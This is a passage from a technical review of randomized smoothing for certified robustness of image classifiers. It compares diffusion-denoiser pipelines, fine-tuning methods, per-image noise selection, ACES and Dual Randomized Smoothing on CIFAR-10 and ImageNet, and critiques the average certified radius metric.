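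Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier had any training for smoothing. On ImageNet, the denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier, BEiT-large, had 305 million. A ResNet-50 trained on noise has 26 million. The certified accuracies in percent are:

| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian training | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
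| Best noise-trained result at each radius | 57 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Diffusion model and BEiT-large | 71 | 54 | 38 | 30 | 13 |

The pipeline leads by 14 points at radius 0.5 and trails by 10 at radius 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suspect that, under heavy noise, the diffusion model "hallucinates" features of a different class. Their smaller sampling budget must also contribute, since they used 10,000 noisy copies and the noise-trained networks had 100,000. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows at most 3 wrong votes in 10,000 but about 100 in 100,000, an error rate more than three times higher.

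On CIFAR-10, they separated external data from fine-tuning. The denoiser had 50 million parameters and learned only from CIFAR-10. They paired it with a Wide ResNet of 36 million parameters that also saw only CIFAR-10, or with a vision transformer (ViT) of 87 million parameters pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Fine-tuning means further training of the classifier on denoised images with cross-entropy:

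| Classifier | External data | Fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | No | No | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| ViT | Yes | No | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Wide ResNet | No | Yes | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT | Yes | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning the Wide ResNet improves certified accuracy as much as switching to the pretrained ViT does at small radii, and more at large ones. When both are fine-tuned, the ViT leads by two or three points up to radius 0.5 and is slightly behind after that. The SmoothAdv experiment showed the same pattern, although here the architecture changes along with the data.

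SmoothAdv with unlabeled images reaches certified accuracies of 80%, 63%, 52% and 40%, which is as good as the fine-tuned ViT at radius 0.25 and better from 0.75. Carlini and colleagues list SmoothAdv with extra data at only 74.9% for radius 0.25 because they leave out networks trained with noise below σ = 0.25. The diffusion pipeline was therefore a smaller advance over 2019 methods on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

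### Why the newer denoisers work better

Besides size, the range of noise used to train the denoiser affects accuracy. Carlini and colleagues trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how accurately the unchanged ViT classified the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 72.3% with one trained on the standard full range. The 2020 method trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, so it did not get this benefit.

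Certified accuracy also depends on the classifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, reran the diffusion pipeline on ImageNet with a smaller ViT that has 81% ordinary accuracy, compared with 89% for BEiT-large. Certified accuracy fell from 71% to 61% at radius 0.5 and from 54% to 41% at radius 1.0. A better ordinary classifier thus adds ten points or more, about as much as all the changes to the loss since Gaussian training have added on ImageNet.

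### Fine-tuning on denoised images

A denoised image differs from the original by the error in the estimated noise, multiplied by σ. An ordinary classifier has not been trained on such errors, and fine-tuning makes it more robust to them. Fine-tuning cannot help when the denoiser has changed the image into one of another class, and training on that image with the original label may even do harm.

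Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, therefore adapted the idea behind CAT-RS, which trains on the noisy copies that a network finds easy. Their method, FT-CADIS, draws M noisy copies of an image, denoises them, and keeps the set S of those that the classifier assigns to the correct class y. If S is empty, it keeps the copy with the highest score for y. The loss is

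L = (1/M) Σ_{x̂ ∈ S} −log F_y(x̂) + λ · 1{all M copies correct} · max_i max_{‖η′_i − η_i‖ ≤ ρ} KL(x + η′_i),

where F is the classifier's softmax output and η_i is the difference between the i-th denoised copy and x. KL(·) is the divergence between the classifier's output at that point and its average output over the M denoised copies. An attack searches for the worst η′_i within a distance ρ. It starts from the denoised image, so its gradients never pass through the large denoiser.

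The classifier may misclassify a copy that is not a hallucination, so Jang and colleagues recompute S at every step. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, freezing the selection at the start lowered the ACR from 0.783 to 0.626, which suggests that many of the copies rejected at first were usable.

On ImageNet, they tuned only 0.9 million of the classifier's 87 million parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Certified accuracy on 1,000 images was 71.9% at radius 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0, 45.8% at 1.5 and 39.4% at 2.0. This is one percentage point higher than Carlini and colleagues' pipeline at radius 0.5 and ten points higher at 2.0, with a much smaller classifier. But the smaller classifier had been pretrained on two billion image–text pairs, so the two methods differ in data as well as training.

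Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, draw noise ε, change it before denoising in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and train the classifier on the result. Changing the noise has the same effect as moving the noisy image, so this is close to SmoothAdv with one noisy copy and the denoiser treated as part of the network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, their single attack step moves the image by about 2.8, which is farther than any radius that can be certified in that setting.

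Their ImageNet experiment keeps the denoiser and an 87-million-parameter classifier fixed and varies only the fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Denoised images | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Denoised images after the attack | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Plain fine-tuning adds five to nine points, and the attack adds up to seven more. But the test set had only 100 images, so each figure has a sampling error of three to five points.

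### One network without a denoiser

Lei and colleagues pretrain the classifier itself, which removes the denoiser and the computation it requires. They add the same noise vector to an image at two adjacent strengths and train a ViT, without labels, to give the two versions similar internal representations while pushing apart those of different images. They then fine-tune the network at each σ with a form of consistency regularization. Training a ViT from scratch with that loss had proved difficult, but after pretraining it converged smoothly.

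Their deeper network certifies 64.0% of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 51.2% at 1.0 and 32.6% at 2.0. Jeong and Shin's ResNet-50, trained with a similar loss, reached 50%, 44% and 24%, so most of the improvement must come from the architecture and the pretraining. When both methods use classifiers of the same size and 10,000 noisy copies of each image, the smaller version beats the diffusion pipeline by 1.6 points at radius 0.5 and 5.8 at 2.0. It certifies an image in 6 seconds, while the pipeline takes almost 4 minutes.

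### Loss against scale on CIFAR-10

Jang and colleagues used the same ViT and denoiser on CIFAR-10 as Carlini and colleagues, which allows a rough separation of the two influences. In the table, "small" is the 110-layer network trained from scratch, and "large" is the pretrained pipeline with about 137 million parameters:

| σ | Network | Training | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
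| 0.25 | Small | Gaussian | 76.6 | 42.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Small | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Large | Cross-entropy | 91.2 | 65.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Large | FT-CADIS | 87.9 | 68.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Small | Gaussian | 47.2 | 34.0 | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| 1.00 | Small | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 |
| 1.00 | Large | Cross-entropy | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| 1.00 | Large | FT-CADIS | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |

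At σ = 0.25, moving to the large pipeline adds 23 points at radius 0.5 and 15 points of clean accuracy. Changing the small network's loss adds 17 points and no clean accuracy. At σ = 1.00, the order reverses at large radii. The better loss adds 11 points to the small network at radius 1.5, while the large pipeline with plain cross-entropy adds 3. With the better losses, the small network is about as good there as one 80 times its size. (Three of the four rows for the large pipeline come from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

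Scale helps more at large radii on ImageNet, perhaps because higher-resolution images tolerate more noise.

### The highest reported figures

As of late 2026, Hedayatnia and colleagues appear to have the highest certified accuracies on ImageNet, with 74%, 64% and 56% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, using 639 million parameters in total. Jang and colleagues reach 71.9%, 60.1% and 45.8% at the same radii with a pipeline of the same size, and their results are better established because Hedayatnia and colleagues evaluated on only 100 images. At radius 2.0, both reach about 40%.

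No single method leads on CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Highest figure (%) | Method | External data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81 | SmoothAdv, 2019 | ImageNet and unlabeled images |
| 0.5 | 68.0 (1,000 images) | FT-CADIS | ImageNet-21k |
| 0.75 | 54.6 (500 images) | Hedayatnia and colleagues | None reported |
| 1.0 | 46.6 (500 images) | Hedayatnia and colleagues | None reported |
| 1.5 | 30.4 | Ensembles trained on noise | None |

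The 46.6% is unusually high, since most other strong methods reach between 36% and 40% at radius 1.0. It comes from a 110-layer network behind the 50-million-parameter denoiser. Hedayatnia and colleagues' baseline, plain fine-tuning, also reaches 42.8%. That is six points more than Carlini and colleagues found with a larger classifier on the full test set, so the sample or the setup may have raised both the 46.6% and the 42.8%.

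Their MNIST results give another reason for caution. They report an ACR of 2.886 at σ = 1.0, while the best earlier method in Jeong and Shin's comparison reached 1.819. With 10,000 copies, the highest possible ACR is 3.2, so reaching 2.886 would require an almost unanimous vote on nearly every digit. Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, and a radius left in those units would explain the high ACR.

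The figures above leave out the 2026 method of Lin and colleagues, whose approximation does not reliably bound the real p_A.

None of these rankings holds network size, data and certification budget fixed. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found that each used a base model with its own tuning or architecture. The controlled comparisons are smaller experiments within individual papers, which vary the data or the fine-tuning for one network at a time. None of them tests MACER, or SmoothAdv's full attack with several noisy copies, on a large pretrained network, so it is unknown whether the ranking of losses from small networks would hold for large pretrained ones.

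## Using more than one noise level or network (2020–2025)

Better losses and larger networks raise certified accuracy at a given noise level, but using the same σ for every image still forces a choice between clean accuracy and large radii. The best σ differs from image to image. For the image in the earlier slab example, σ = 0.25 gave almost twice the certified radius of σ = 1.0. For an image in a slab four times as wide, σ = 1.0 would typically give the larger certified radius, 3.6 compared with 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

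### Choosing the noise level by gradient ascent

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, search for the best σ separately for each image. They maximize the soft radius

R(σ) = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(ẑ_A) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B)],

where ẑ_A and ẑ_B are the average softmax probabilities of the top two classes at noise level σ. MACER maximizes the same quantity by changing the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and σ changes:

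1. Start from the σ used in training.
2. Draw n vectors ε from N(0, I) and run the copies x + σε through the network.
3. Compute R(σ) and its derivative with respect to σ.
4. Move σ a small step in the direction that increases R, and repeat.

Usually n is 1, so each step relies on a single noisy copy. Súkeník and colleagues report that the method also clips the average probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98. Once ẑ_A exceeds 0.98, the expression in brackets is constant, so R grows in proportion to σ and the search always increases σ for such images.

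Training can use the same search. On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues trained with a fixed σ for 50 epochs. For the remaining 150, they updated each image's σ by one ascent step before each weight update and carried it over to the next epoch. Any training loss can follow the search, and they tried Gaussian training, SmoothAdv and MACER. With Gaussian training, the best certified accuracies at each radius were, in percent:

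| σ in training | σ in certification | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 79.9 | 40.1 | 20.2 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Fixed | Per image | 77.2 | 47.8 | 27.6 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Per image | Per image | 79.8 | 50.4 | 29.1 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

Most of the gain at radii 0.5 and 1.0 comes from choosing σ for each image at certification. With SmoothAdv and MACER, also training with per-image noise added less than one percentage point at radius 0.5. It helped more on ImageNet with Gaussian training, where choosing σ per image at certification raised certified accuracy at that radius from 49.0% to 53.6%, and adding per-image noise in training raised it to 58.4%.

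### Why the ordinary certificate fails

Choosing a noise level for each image invalidates the certificate for the same reason as choosing ensemble weights for each image. The certificate at x assumes that the noise level is σ(x) for every input, but an attacked image x′ gets its own noise level, σ(x′).

In high dimensions, a small change in σ can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, noise vectors have an average length of 27.7 and a standard deviation of only 0.35. Suppose the base classifier returns "dog" for every point within 26.6 of x and "cat" everywhere else. About one noisy copy in a thousand lands inside this ball, so "cat" has a p_A of 0.999 and the standard formula gives a radius of 1.55. At σ = 0.475, the average length falls to 26.3, about four copies in five land inside the ball, and the smoothed classifier returns "dog". In two dimensions, a ball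 that contained 0.10% of the copies at σ = 0.5 would contain only 0.11% at σ = 0.475.

Súkeník and colleagues proved that the worst case is a ball when the neighbor gets less noise and everything outside a ball when it gets more. They derived how far σ can fall before certification becomes impossible at any distance. For p_A = 0.999, the neighbor's σ must be at least 90.8% of the original on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. Certifying a useful radius requires the two noise levels to be even closer. The search by Alfarra and colleagues changes σ much more, from 0.5 to 0.368 and from 0.25 to 0.423 in their two illustrated examples.

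Súkeník and colleagues also built a method that stays within the limit by letting σ change by at most a factor of e^(rt) over a distance t, with r = 0.01 or 0.02. It adds more noise to images that are far from their 20 nearest training images. At the typical distance between unrelated CIFAR-10 images, r = 0.01 allows noise levels to differ by at most 17%. The method certified more images than constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by softening the sudden drop at the sampling ceiling, but it generally did worse at 0.50. Clean accuracy did not change significantly.

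### Storing earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a later version of their paper and restore the guarantee by adding a memory. The classifier stores every image it has labeled, with its label and certified ball. If a new image falls inside a stored ball but would get a different label, it receives the stored label, and its ball shrinks to fit inside the stored one. If the new image lies outside but the two balls overlap, the new ball shrinks until they no longer overlap.

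In their experiments, the balls around images with different labels never overlapped, so the memory never changed a result. This is unsurprising for test images, which are usually much farther apart than the certified radii. It is not evidence about attacked images, which an attacker places close to the originals.

The repair also makes the answers depend on the order of the queries. Súkeník and colleagues make this objection to a similar method by Wang and colleagues and extend it to this one. An attacker could submit an altered image first, and the clean original would then get the same wrong label if it fell inside the stored ball. Erasing the memory would void the guarantees already given, so a face-recognition system at a secure entrance, for example, could never restart.

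### A certified choice between two networks

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, keep σ fixed and vary the network instead. Their architecture, ACES, has three parts:

- The core network is an ordinary, accurate classifier that sees the image without noise and offers no guarantee.
- The certification network is a smoothed classifier.
- The selector decides which of the two labels the image, and is itself smoothed.

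The networks can be trained separately. For ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues used a pretrained EfficientNet-B7 as the core network and a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv or consistency regularization as the certification network. The selector can be a separate network trained as a binary classifier, but they found a simpler rule based on entropy more effective. They compute the entropy of the certification network's softmax output for each noisy copy and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. The copy counts as a vote for the certification network if this entropy is at most a threshold θ. Changing θ adjusts the balance between accuracy and robustness without retraining.

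A certificate for ACES has to rule out two kinds of failure within the radius, a change in the selector's choice and a change in the certification network's label. The procedure therefore computes a lower bound p_S on the selector's vote share and a lower bound p_A on the label's vote share, each with half the usual error probability. If the selector chooses the certification network, the certified radius is

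R = σ Φ⁻¹(min(p_A, p_S)).

If the selector chooses the core network, the certified radius is 0. If its vote is inconclusive, ACES returns a label only when both networks agree on it.

On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 0.5, with a consistency-trained certification network, the results in percent were:

| θ | Sent to certification network | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
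| 0.1 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| 0.2 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 30.0 |
| 0.3 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 32.8 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 42.2 | 34.6 |

Lowering θ from 1.0 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by 13 points and lowers certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 3 points. Lowering it to 0.1 instead raises clean accuracy by 25 points and lowers certified accuracy at that radius by 14. Low entropy is a good sign that an image can be certified. At θ = 0.1, the selector's choice stays the same up to radius 1.0 for 31.8% of images, and nearly 90% of those also have a correct label certified to that radius.

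ACES can also certify more images at large radii than a single smoothed network with similar clean accuracy. With σ = 1.0, one ACES setting has a clean accuracy of 66% and certifies 22.6% of images at radius 2.0. The consistency-trained network with the highest clean accuracy, 63%, uses σ = 0.25 and certifies none at that radius. However, the additional clean accuracy comes from labels without any guarantee, because an attacker only has to fool an ordinary classifier when an image goes to the core network.

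The loss used for the certification network also affects the selector. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the threshold θ = 0.5 sends 86% of images to the certification network when it is trained with MACER, 57% with consistency training and 20% with SmoothAdv. MACER trains for high confidence, which lowers entropy, so each network needs its own threshold.

### Two smoothed stages

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, published in December 2025, combines per-image noise with a certified choice. A smoothed network, the variance estimator, first chooses σ for an image from a short list, usually 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image at that noise level. (The 2024 method with a similar name is unrelated.)

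Suppose the estimator provably returns the same σ everywhere within a distance R_σ of x, and the classifier smoothed at that σ provably returns the same label within R_c. Then any attacked image closer to x than both distances gets the same σ and the same label, so the certified radius is min(R_σ, R_c). Without the first certificate, an attacker could change the label by altering the image so that the estimator returns a different σ.

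The limit that Súkeník and colleagues proved applies to noise levels that vary inside the certified ball. Here σ is constant inside the ball, though it can jump to any other value outside it, so the ordinary certificate applies and the limit does not. The paper attributes this to its proof, which is based on how fast a smoothed function can change, but any proof of the ordinary certificate would work.

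Each stage gets half the error probability, which barely reduces the radius. At σ = 1.0, when 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288. The estimator runs at a fixed σ of 1.0, the highest level on the list, so that its sampling ceiling does not limit the result.

### Training the variance estimator

The estimator learns from labels that give the best σ for each training image. To find them, the method certifies every image at each candidate noise level with the current classifier and picks the level with the largest radius. Standard certification of a whole training set would take a great deal of computation, so the method uses only 100 noisy copies of each image per level. A rough estimate is enough because the radii are used only to choose training labels. On CIFAR-10, using 1,000 or 10,000 copies or training on only 20% of the images made little difference. The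 method leaves out images that it cannot certify at any level.

Some wrong choices matter much more than others. The paper gives the example of one image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three noise levels and another with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The wrong σ loses everything for the first image and only 0.1 for the second. The method therefore replaces the single best level with a soft label:

y_i = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j),

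where R_i is the radius at level i. The soft labels for the middle level are 0.71 for the first image and 0.36 for the second, so training pushes hard only where the choice matters. In the experiments, soft labels made the estimator pick the exact best level less often, but they also made large losses of radius rarer.

The estimator must also be robust, or R_σ will limit the final radius. Its loss therefore includes consistency regularization, which penalizes disagreement between its predictions on noisy copies of an image. The penalty's weight grows with the radius that the classifier could certify for each image, because matching a larger radius requires more of the estimator's votes to agree, from 62% at a radius of 0.3 to 98% at 2.0. A stronger penalty lowers accuracy slightly at small radii and raises it at larger ones. The loss also gives more weight to noise levels that are rarely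 the best, since training could otherwise neglect them.

### Training a classifier for several noise levels

On CIFAR-10, the classifier consists of the diffusion denoiser and pretrained ViT used by Carlini and colleagues, which already work at all three noise levels. Fine-tuning on denoised images is the same as for a fixed σ, except that the estimator chooses σ for each training image. This trains the classifier on each image at the noise level that would probably be used to classify it. Retraining the estimator on the fine-tuned classifier improves results further, mostly at medium radii, but more rounds add little.

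All this took about 19.5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, computing the labels alone took about 5,400, even with 100 copies per level.

### Results at small and large radii

The main comparison is with Multiscale, a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify an image. The CIFAR-10 results, with 10,000 noisy copies, were:

| Classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
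|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The fine-tuned dual classifier beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except 0, where it is six percentage points behind. The paper highlights gains of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, which are relative and amount to about six percentage points each.

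Compared with a fixed noise level, the dual classifier does worse than the paper suggests. Without fine-tuning, it certifies fewer images than fixed σ = 0.50 at every listed radius up to 1.25, and fewer than fixed σ = 1.00 beyond that. Choosing σ perfectly for every image would give at least 86.6% clean accuracy and 57.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The estimator's mistakes and limited robustness lower these figures by at least 18 and 16 points, respectively.

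The fixed-noise classifiers in this comparison were not fine-tuned, and fine-tuning narrows the gap. Compared with the same type of ViT and denoiser fine-tuned at σ = 1.00, the dual classifier has 16 points higher clean accuracy and 6 points higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5. But it certifies only 17.8% of images at radius 1.25, about as many as the fixed-noise pipeline certifies at radius 1.5.

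The ImageNet results show more clearly what the method can offer:

| Classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Compared with fixed σ = 0.50, the dual classifier loses at most about four points up to radius 1.5 and certifies 17% of images at radius 2.0, where the fixed level certifies none. No single noise level in the table does both. Multiscale and fixed σ = 1.00 are still better choices when radius 2.0 matters most.

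Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing and an average of 20.2 for Multiscale. The 60% increase over standard smoothing is the same for every image, while Multiscale can need up to three full rounds.

### How much of the trade-off remains

The certificate does not require the same classifier at every noise level, so the estimator can route images between separate networks, each trained for its own σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* tested this with a denoising pipeline fine-tuned at σ = 0.25 and a network from Sun and colleagues that is strong at large radii. Using better networks improved the combined curve. Any of the earlier training methods could produce these networks, but the result for each image can be no better than that of the network chosen for it.

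The list of noise levels has a strong effect of its own. With the same classifier on CIFAR-10, and only the estimator trained, the certified accuracies were:

| Noise levels | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 25.9 | 11.6 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 69.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

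(The paper lists the clean accuracy with three levels as 68.3% in one table and 69.3% in another.)

With two noise levels, the method gains five points of clean accuracy over fixed σ = 0.5 and loses one to three points at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Adding σ = 1.0 to the list lets the method certify 3.5% of images at radius 2.0 but lowers accuracy by four to nine points at every radius up to 1.5, which is much the same trade-off as with a single noise level.

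One likely reason is that the estimator is itself a smoothed classifier with a single noise level, which must be at least as high as the highest on the list. Adding σ = 1.0 therefore doubles the estimator's noise, even for images that need only σ = 0.25. A longer list also makes the estimator's choice harder, and because the experiment changed the list and the noise together, it does not show how much each mattered.

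## The dispute over average certified radius (2024–2026)

Zhai and colleagues adopted the ACR, the area under the certified accuracy curve, to rank classifiers whose curves cross. The ACR is also a lower bound on the average distance from an input to the nearest successful attack, which is how Jeong and Shin define a classifier's robustness.

In a 2024 preprint, later published at ICML 2025, Sun and colleagues call on researchers to permanently abandon the average certified radius (ACR). They argue that useless classifiers can score well on it, and that trying to increase it has led training methods to neglect hard images.

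### A constant classifier can score well

A classifier that always returns the same class never changes its answer, so its certificates hold at any radius. If it returns the most common of K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the test images. All N noisy copies of an image receive the same class, so its ACR is at least

(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

where α is the permitted error probability, usually 0.001. The expression grows without limit as N increases. Sun and colleagues conclude that a trivial classifier can reach any ACR, M, given more than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ) noisy copies per image. (Their proof prints this fraction upside down.)

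They illustrate the problem with two equally common classes at σ = 1. One classifier is constant, and the other gives the correct class on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The second has perfect clean accuracy and the first only 50%, but their ACRs are close:

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
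| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 50 copies, the constant classifier's lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/50), or 0.87, which gives a radius of 1.13 on half the images and an ACR of 0.565. The other classifier gets 45 of the 50 votes, which supports a bound of only 0.71 and a radius of 0.544. As N grows, its radius approaches a limit of 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius keeps rising. At the standard 100,000 copies, the ACR is 1.91 for the constant classifier and 1.26 for the other. The results for 100 and 200 copies are so close that random variation in the votes could reverse the ranking there, but the ranking clearly depends on the certification budget.

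The theorem matters less in practice when there are more classes. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, a constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38 with the standard budget, compared with 0.534 for Gaussian training. To match the best trained network's 0.844, it would need more than 10¹⁷ noisy copies per image. Raising the noise is much easier, since the constant classifier reaches 0.86 at σ = 2.25 with the standard budget. Comparing classifiers at a fixed σ prevents this, so an ACR means little unless the noise level is reported with it.

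### What the average rewards

For real networks, the more important objection is that ACR favors easy images. The radius grows fastest when p_A is already close to 1, and changes in p_A below one half add nothing to it.

This imbalance comes from the formula for the radius, not from taking an average. An image whose radius grows from 2.3 to 3.0 gains 0.7 of protection, and the ACR counts that the same as a gain from 0 to 0.7. Dividing the ACR by the largest certifiable radius gives the average certified accuracy against an attacker whose strength is equally likely to be any value up to that radius, so the ACR suits someone who faces such an attacker. If every attack has a norm below 0.5, any radius gained beyond 0.5 is worthless, but the ACR still counts it in full.

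The network that Sun and colleagues trained to have a high ACR shows how much this weighting matters. At σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 59.3%, compared with 68.7% for Gaussian training. The certified accuracy curves of the two networks cross at a radius of about 0.35. Sun and colleagues' network loses only about 0.017 of ACR from its lower accuracy below that radius and gains about 0.215 from its higher accuracy above it.

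### Easy and hard images in trained networks

Sun and colleagues plotted the distribution of p_A over the CIFAR-10 test set for each training method. Here p_A is the share of an image's noisy copies that are classified correctly. The newer methods produce more images with p_A near 0 and more near 1 than Gaussian training does. At every noise level, Gaussian training has the most images above any p_A threshold between 0.5 and about 0.65. But at σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.65 gives a radius of only 0.19, so this advantage is limited to clean accuracy and very small perturbations.

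They also measured the average length of the loss gradient on easy and hard images at σ = 0.5, as a proxy for how strongly each group influences training:

| Training | Ratio of easy to hard | Easy images | Hard images | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.45 | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 0.99 | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.74 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 5.60 | 5.62 | 0.68 |
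| CAT-RS | 4.28 | 30.45 | 7.12 | 0.76 |

Gaussian training has the lowest ratio because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks once an image is classified correctly. All the newer methods shift the balance toward easy images. CAT-RS does this intentionally, by dropping the hardest noisy copies from its loss and adding a worst-case term mostly for easy images. But the ratio does not predict the ACR closely. SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than consistency regularization but a lower ACR.

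The claim that all current methods sacrifice hard images is too broad. On ImageNet, Zhai and colleagues reported higher clean accuracy for MACER than for Gaussian training, with 64% against 57% at σ = 0.50 and 48% against 44% at σ = 1.00. The critique's ImageNet comparison omits MACER. MACER's advantage may come from its longer training and extra noisy copies of each image, because the advantage disappears on CIFAR-10 against a stronger baseline. At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues measured 81% for MACER and 75% for Gaussian training with one noisy copy per image. Sun and colleagues used four copies for Gaussian training and measured 81.3%, against 78.7% for MACER.

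### Raising the ACR by neglecting hard images

If the ACR mainly rewards easy images, a method that openly concentrates on them should score well. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, with four noisy copies per image:

- **Discarding.** After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, they estimate p_A for every training image from 100 noisy copies and permanently remove the images below 0.4 or 0.5. The number of training steps stays the same. This leaves 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.50 and 58% at σ = 1.00.
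- **Reweighting.** Every ten epochs, they classify 16 noisy copies of each remaining image and compute a lower bound p̂ on p_A. They then sample images in proportion to max(1, Φ⁻¹(p̂)/Φ⁻¹(0.75)). An image with 16 correct copies gets a weight of 1.64, one with 15 gets 1.13, and all others get 1.
- **Adversarial noise.** If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, an attack changes the noise in up to six small steps until the network makes a mistake. After each step, it rescales the noise to its original length. Copies that the network already misclassifies stay as they are.

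The rescaling keeps the altered noise vector as likely as the original, because the Gaussian density depends only on a vector's length. Training on these vectors still differs from training on random noise, because the attack selects the harmful ones.

The ablation at σ = 0.50 separates the effects. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| Change to Gaussian training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
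|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Discarding | 0.627 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| Reweighting | 0.662 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 16.2 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 16.7 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.701 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 34.5 | 22.1 |
| Reweighting and adversarial noise | 0.741 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.6 | 29.1 |
| All three | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

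(The first row comes from the paper's main comparison. Its ablation table uses an older baseline of 0.525 at this noise level, which makes the gains look larger.)

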